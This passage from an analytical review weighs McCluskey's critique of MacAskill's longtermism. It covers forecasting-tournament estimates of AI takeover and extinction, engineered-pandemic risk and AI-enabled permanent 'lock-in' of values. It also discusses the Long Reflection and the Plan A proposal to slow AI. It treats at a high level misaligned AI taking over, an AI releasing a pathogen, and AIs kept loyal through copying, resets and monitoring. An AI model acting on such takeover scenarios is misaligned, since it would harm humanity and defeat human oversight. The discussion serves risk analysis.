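The AI extinction figures are not directly comparable with MacAskill's 3% or Lifland's 35%, which are for AI takeover, because a takeover that most people survive would not count as extinction. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, and AI causes extinction only by taking over, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies roughly a 1.5% chance of takeover and the experts' 3% implies roughly 12%. MacAskill's figure is between the two, closer to the superforecasters', and Lifland's is far above both.

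Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

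McCluskey published his own account in 2023. In 2022 he had thought AI was underhyped, but many superforecasters saw the latest progress as more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. He understood their view, because anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. His main success in persuading anyone was with a man who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had other doubts they never discussed.

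He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. The tournament partly supports this guess. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' figure, so the two groups also disagreed about how dangerous such AI would be.

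McCluskey was no more impressed by the experts. He felt he knew as much about AI risk as any he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a fraction of the participants. The superforecasters grew more sceptical about AI as the discussions went on. He wondered whether to treat this as evidence, but decided that much of the movement may have been "the blind leading the blind". He gave more weight to the fact that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later changed their minds.

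The organizers may also have recruited experts who were already worried, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The wording of the questions may have affected the forecasts too. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organizers changed how they asked the question. Estimates of such small probabilities shift easily, and even the forecasters' medians deserve considerable doubt.

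The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the short-term questions to resolve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

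McCluskey was right that most participants underestimated AI. He also expected far more spending on it than they did. His median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run of 2030 was $12 billion, compared with $100 million among the sceptics and $156 million among those most concerned about AI.

But being right about AI's progress doesn't make someone right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions also covered topics like hydrogen prices and carbon capture, where accuracy reveals little about who understands AI. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The results give the sceptics good reason to revise their expectations of what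 AI will be able to do, but they can't show how often powerful AI would escape human control.

### Engineered pandemics

The biorisk experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by engineered pathogen was 1%, the figure in the book that McCluskey found too high. The superforecasters' median was a hundred times lower. But only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and Williams warns that they don't represent the field, partly because the organizers recruited through groups that work on existential risk. The organizers also kept these questions out of the main discussions because they feared participants would spread dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an estimate in writing.

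The experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with their 1% estimate. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by governments and for attacks by anyone else, while the superforecasters' medians were slightly above zero. The experts' median could be zero even if a few of them expected the worst, and much could change between 2050 and 2100. But Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

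Other forecasters shared McCluskey's reason for doubt. One wrote that states have little incentive to use biological weapons on a mass scale because bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to aim. This is a good argument about states, which usually want to defeat an enemy without killing their own people. It is weaker for someone who wants to kill everyone, because bullets don't spread by themselves. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, such as a dangerous virus escaping from a laboratory, because they don't involve anyone choosing a weapon.

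The table also suggests that the two groups disagree about how a catastrophe would end. Dividing the superforecasters' medians suggests that an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have about a one in 80 chance of going on to kill nearly everyone. The experts' medians suggest one in three. For AI the two groups are much closer, at roughly one in six and one in four. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but the superforecasters seem to think that some people would almost always survive a pandemic. That is a stronger reason to doubt the 1% than the one McCluskey gives, because it applies both to accidents and to deliberate attempts to kill everyone.

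During the tournament in 2022, McCluskey raised his estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes other than humans from 0.01% to 2%. Another participant had pointed out that an alien invasion would count as such a cause. McCluskey thought some kind of alien police force might be watching from within about ten light years and become nervous this century about humanity's ability to colonize other systems. His new estimate was higher than the 1% he found too high for engineered pandemics.

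His argument about easier methods could weaken if AI made biological weapons easier to build. Most teams in the tournament already expected technology to increase the number of people who could create a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some reassurance about beginners, who may lack practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach, but less about trained biologists or the much stronger models that have appeared since.

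## Whether people can steer the distant future or fix its values

Preventing extinction clearly changes the distant future, because it determines whether anyone will be there. Trajectory change is harder. To improve the values of later civilizations, someone has to find a point where those values could go either way, push them in a good direction, and make the change last. MacAskill spends one chapter arguing that such points exist and another on how values could become permanent. McCluskey has doubts about both, and about whether anyone can tell which direction is good.

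### Abolition and the Korean border

One of MacAskill's clearest examples of a few people changing history is the border between North and South Korea. In August 1945 two American officers picked the 38th parallel from a map to divide the Soviet and American occupation zones, and tens of millions of people have lived very different lives because of it. In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey accepts that the border was arbitrary, but objects that the people behind it were "pretty clueless" about whether they were helping future generations. MacAskill's three factors (significance, persistence and contingency) don't capture this problem, since the border does well on all three even though the people who drew it weren't steering the future.

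The abolition of slavery is a better example, because the campaigners wanted the result they got. MacAskill traces the movement to a few Quakers, including Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados and used theatrical protests to shame slave-owning Quakers. Organized campaigning began in London in the late 1780s, and Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown for his view that abolition was not inevitable. Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that plenty of people in Britain already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone acted on it. During the American Revolution each side blamed the other for slavery, which turned it into a political issue. The slave trade was flourishing when the abolition campaign began, so falling profits can't explain it. Britain later used its diplomatic and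 military power to make other countries give up the trade, and Brown thinks slavery could otherwise have lasted well into the twentieth century.

McCluskey can easily imagine that the Quakers affected when slaves were freed, but he considers the evidence about what would have happened without them fairly weak. Brown largely agrees. He says that if Thomas Clarkson, whom he regards as the movement's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, but there is no way to know. According to a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he believes there are "very nearby worlds" where abolitionism never took off, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he is careful not to call abolition unlikely or highly contingent. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill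 stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy the abolitionists, because some of the circumstances, such as the American Revolution, were outside the abolitionists' control.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich convinced McCluskey that most of the pressure for abolition came from cultural changes centuries earlier that attracted Protestants to universal rules. MacAskill allows that something like this might be true. If it is, the people responsible for the key changes could hardly have predicted that they would lead to abolition.

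Henrich's account explains why so many people disapproved of slavery better than it explains why they acted when they did. Protestant merchants had traded slaves for well over a century before the campaign began. Old cultural changes could have produced the disapproval, and the Revolution and the Quakers could have turned it into law. The activists would then deserve credit for the timing, but nobody can say whether slavery would have ended by now without them.

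### Guessing better than chance

McCluskey's one concession to MacAskill here is that the breadth of these cultural changes weakly suggests that people can do better than random at guessing whether their effects will be good.

This is a bigger concession than it seems. Suppose an action will raise or lower the value of the future by an amount *V*, and the person choosing it guesses the direction correctly with probability *p*. The expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*V*, or (2*p* − 1)*V*. At 50% it is zero, but at 51% it is 2% of *V*, which is enormous if *V* covers millions of years. So a longtermist needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. But someone who is right 49% of the time does just as much expected harm, and people can't find out whether they are above or below 50%, because the results arrive long after they die.

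The abolitionists correctly predicted the direction of change, but they were wrong about how the next twenty years would go. Brown says they expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade ended. It didn't, and they needed a second campaign to free the people already enslaved.

McCluskey questions whether becoming a longtermist makes anyone better at helping future generations. As an example of failure, he cites the book's account of the Qin dynasty, which planned an empire that would last 10,000 generations but fell after 15 years. Although the Qin didn't achieve the lasting rule they wanted, they did influence the distant future, since later dynasties kept their standardized script and much of their centralized government for two thousand years.

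McCluskey also worries that concern for a more distant future will make people more hypocritical. He draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that we think about nearby things in practical detail and about distant things in terms of abstract ideals. In this "far mode" it is easy to endorse noble aims that have little effect on what we do. McCluskey wondered whether this was a digression, but decided it was relevant because the book has sections on choosing a career and building a movement.

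The history of slavery partly supports Hanson. Wyman-McCarthy describes how Britons treated the colonies as lying "beyond the line", where ordinary moral standards were looser, and Brown found that many people were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing. Campaigners countered this by making slavery visible. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, but nobody can produce a comparable picture of people in the year 30,000.

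But the same history suggests that mixed motives don't have to ruin a cause. Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself, and the Quakers first turned against slaveholding partly to strengthen their identity as Quakers. A longtermist who talks about the next million years mostly to be admired could still do some good. The larger danger is that people can't tell from abstract ideals when a plan is going wrong.

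### How AI could make values permanent

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes his view that many moral outlooks are competing and none has won, but that new technology could end this competition. MacAskill thinks AI could let ideas influence society for millions of years, whereas writing has let them do so for thousands.

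MacAskill's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any task a person can. Someone could give an AGI their own goals, or write down the future they want and have the AGI pursue it. Because an AGI is software, it could copy itself exactly onto new machines and never die. If its owners then used it to dominate the world, perhaps by conquest, no rival values would be left to displace theirs. McCluskey reads the book as suggesting that this lock-in of values is as dangerous as extinction.

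McCluskey sees plenty of cases where some sort of lock-in appears to have caused arbitrary harm for decades or more, and he doesn't rule out permanent lock-in. But AI would seem to need some novel properties to make lock-in permanent, and he says the book isn't clear enough about those properties to be compelling. Holden Karnofsky, who is on MacAskill's side, had the same difficulty. He argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, but admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

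*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest answer. MacAskill cited an earlier version in the book, but the detail McCluskey wanted is in the 2023 paper. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would have to do three things.

An institution could keep an exact record of its goals by storing a whole AI mind that understands what the founders wanted. People could consult it about problems the founders never imagined, where a written constitution leaves gaps. To stop the record decaying, the institution would keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies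 on different continents protects against accidents that would destroy a whole building.

Error correction guarantees only that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but an AI also has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. To prevent this drift, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI for each important decision, brief several copies in different ways, and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and even technology.

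An institution that already dominated the world could use loyal AIs to defeat its opponents. Authoritarian governments depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them, but this institution could give those jobs to AIs. The AIs could outnumber everyone else and watch for anyone building weapons or trying to leave for space.

From this, McCluskey can see which properties of AI matter. People can exactly copy an AI, reset it, test it thousands of times, perhaps read its thoughts, and manufacture more of it, which they have never been able to do with a human official. Living forever matters less than the book implies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

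The argument is weakest on whether an AI's goals would stay stable. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving information and defeating opponents, but less so about preventing goals from drifting, and they admit they can't identify and rule out every source of change. They also assume that people will learn to give AI the goals they intend, and think that misaligned AI will probably end up in charge if people fail. McCluskey was therefore right that the argument depends on properties AI might not have, but it is no longer fair to call those properties unspecified after this paper.

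Schliesser objects that the scheme needs most of the world's great powers to agree to set it up, which he thinks amounts to assuming world peace. But a conqueror would not need anyone's agreement, and Schliesser points out that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting values resulted from conquest. His objection does show that the paper is far from a forecast, since Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

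### Competition and entrenchment

Hanson criticized the book's account of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values change. Software doesn't die, but people keep changing it, and it stops working as the world around it changes. It is also easy to imagine immortal beings that keep competing. Hanson thought a permanent takeover might happen only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than all of humanity, which he doubted would happen.

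Resetting and testing are a reasonable reply to Hanson's point about values. A city's values change because its people change, and it can't restart from a saved copy of its founders. Hanson's point about control is stronger. An institution that refuses to learn anything that might change its values could lose to one that keeps learning, so it has to dominate its rivals first. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would have to face alien competitors in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that exception, but a billion years of bad values would still concern a longtermist.

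In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill is much clearer than in the book. He now prefers to talk about events with extremely persistent effects, because a society can keep its values indefinitely while remaining free to change them. He also describes how such events could happen without a single ruler. Two countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty forever, or star systems could be so easy to defend that whoever claims them first keeps them.

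Hanson and McCluskey both doubt that one power will inevitably dominate, but their doubt does not rule out these cases. MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI would speed up AI development and turn a small lead into a decisive one. McCluskey is less sure. *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025) gives his comments on a scenario in which only two AI projects matter. He expected three to six to matter. He didn't know whether being three months behind would make a project irrelevant, and he was still asking how stable an AI's goals would be.

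MacAskill's most useful new idea is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold power for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40, and so on. It doesn't need to know at the start how to last forever. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which would take over 10 million. This result depends on each stage being twice as long as the one before, and the Qin fell before completing the second. But if AI gives rulers a way to keep extending their hold, the long history of failed empires is weaker evidence against lock-in than it looks.

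MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would leave about two thirds of it undecided in 2100. Some longtermists still doubt that people can steer the distant future, and the post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* repeats the old worry that it is extremely hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now.

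### The Long Reflection

If values might become permanent, it makes sense to improve them first. MacAskill and Ord proposed a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and postpones irreversible choices until its moral understanding has matured. In the book, MacAskill says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before settling other stars. McCluskey calls the idea "just plain common sense" on one level, but he can't see how it would work.

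Someone would have to enforce the Long Reflection. If a few groups sent out self-replicating spacecraft and founded colonies in other solar systems, it would be hard to get all of civilization to follow one morality. Nobody knows how small such a craft could be, so anything resembling space travel would need regulation as strict as America's rules on nuclear power. The more obvious versions of the Long Reflection would therefore probably require a powerful world government, and they could also cripple innovation, possibly permanently.

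From private conversations, McCluskey gathered that the smartest advocates expect a single AI to take over the world whatever happens. In that case the Long Reflection has few additional drawbacks, because a central power will exist anyway. But McCluskey doesn't consider such a takeover the default outcome, and MacAskill put the chance of AI takeover this century at 3%. If no AI takes over, the Long Reflection would require creating a central power, which has real drawbacks.

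MacAskill's later work makes the enforcement problem look worse. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy could send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. An advanced civilization could easily spare that much energy, so one group that broke the rules could have large, irreversible effects.

McCluskey's one example of something like a Long Reflection without a strong government is the Amish. They avoid many risks under an approach to government he calls roughly anarchist, but their progress is dramatically slower. He can just about imagine AIs persuading everyone to copy parts of this approach, but says that if MacAskill has that in mind, "he's hiding it fairly well". The Amish show that people can hold back from technology voluntarily. But they don't have to stop their neighbours from adopting it,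 whereas a Long Reflection would fail if even one determined group left to settle other stars.

Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and promote reflection could also lock in its own values, which is the outcome it was meant to prevent. He complained that MacAskill hadn't considered this. MacAskill did describe a "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions must become permanent to prevent a worse lock-in, but that only restates the problem.

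He has since taken the danger more seriously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he co-wrote, describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make the future permanently 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. The future's expected value would be 99% of its potential without the government and 95% with it, so the world would be better off running the risk. The 5% is invented, but any permanent loss above 1% would give the same answer.

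MacAskill has also stopped treating the Long Reflection as the only goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents it as one possible form of "viatopia", his name for a society on track for a near-best future without having chosen which one. Such a society might keep many options open, have very little risk of catastrophe and encourage people to reflect on their values. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests more practical steps, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

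McCluskey had written that the book's advice was probably not dangerous, mainly because it was too vague to have much value. These proposals are more specific. A temporary treaty is also far less frightening than a permanent world government. But someone would still have to enforce a ban on claiming resources in space, and his objection started with the need for enforcement.

### Plan A

By July 2026 McCluskey was supporting a different global agreement. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), he reviewed a proposal by the group behind the scenario he had discussed in 2025. Governments would agree to slow AI down, share research openly, monitor data centres and limit the growth of computing power and robots. Around 2035, when AI matched the best human experts at nearly every task, they would almost completely stop making it more capable, which would give safety research time to catch up. The group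 guesses that in 2040 people would hand control to AIs that they were fairly sure were aligned with human interests.

McCluskey largely endorses this advice, with many small doubts. The planners seem confident of a multipolar outcome, in which many AIs or groups hold comparable power. McCluskey is about 70% confident of this. He is nervous about secret AI projects and doesn't know whether China and the United States could agree on a limit for robots. But he compares the plan with the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which he thinks "wasn't hopelessly far from working".

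He is more sceptical of Plan S, the group's alternative, a nearly complete halt of unspecified length. Under this plan, AI research would become as taboo as human cloning and progress would slow at least tenfold. McCluskey thinks enforcing this would take massive and intrusive surveillance with the help of AI, because the line between acceptable and forbidden research would be unclear. There might be only a modest window between AI becoming good enough to enforce the slowdown and it being too late to help. He also expects a halt to hold back some of the more promising safety research.

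As in 2022, McCluskey doesn't expect a single AI to take control by default, and he distrusts attempts to put everything on hold. But he now accepts more global enforcement. His 2022 review raised a powerful world government as an obstacle to the Long Reflection, whereas he now supports detailed international controls on the most important technology of the time. Plan A leaves national governments in place, though, and would hardly cripple innovation. Its planners forecast that American output would grow by a bit over 80% a year. McCluskey guesses 30% to 60% under the weaker restrictions he expects.

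This doesn't mean McCluskey now supports the Long Reflection. Plan A buys time to make AI safe, not to work out what humanity should value, and it ends with people handing over control, which may be the hardest choice to reverse. McCluskey notes that the planners avoid saying the handover would be wise. They allow about fourteen years before it, whereas MacAskill would have humanity reflect for centuries.

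McCluskey's hopes for Plan A also depend on technology that could make lock-in easier. He gives about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time, and he expects AI to get much better at enforcing agreements. In Finnveden and colleagues' account, a permanent institution would use very similar tools to check that its AIs were loyal. McCluskey doesn't make this connection, but if his forecast is right, AI will soon have some of the properties he thought the book had left unclear.
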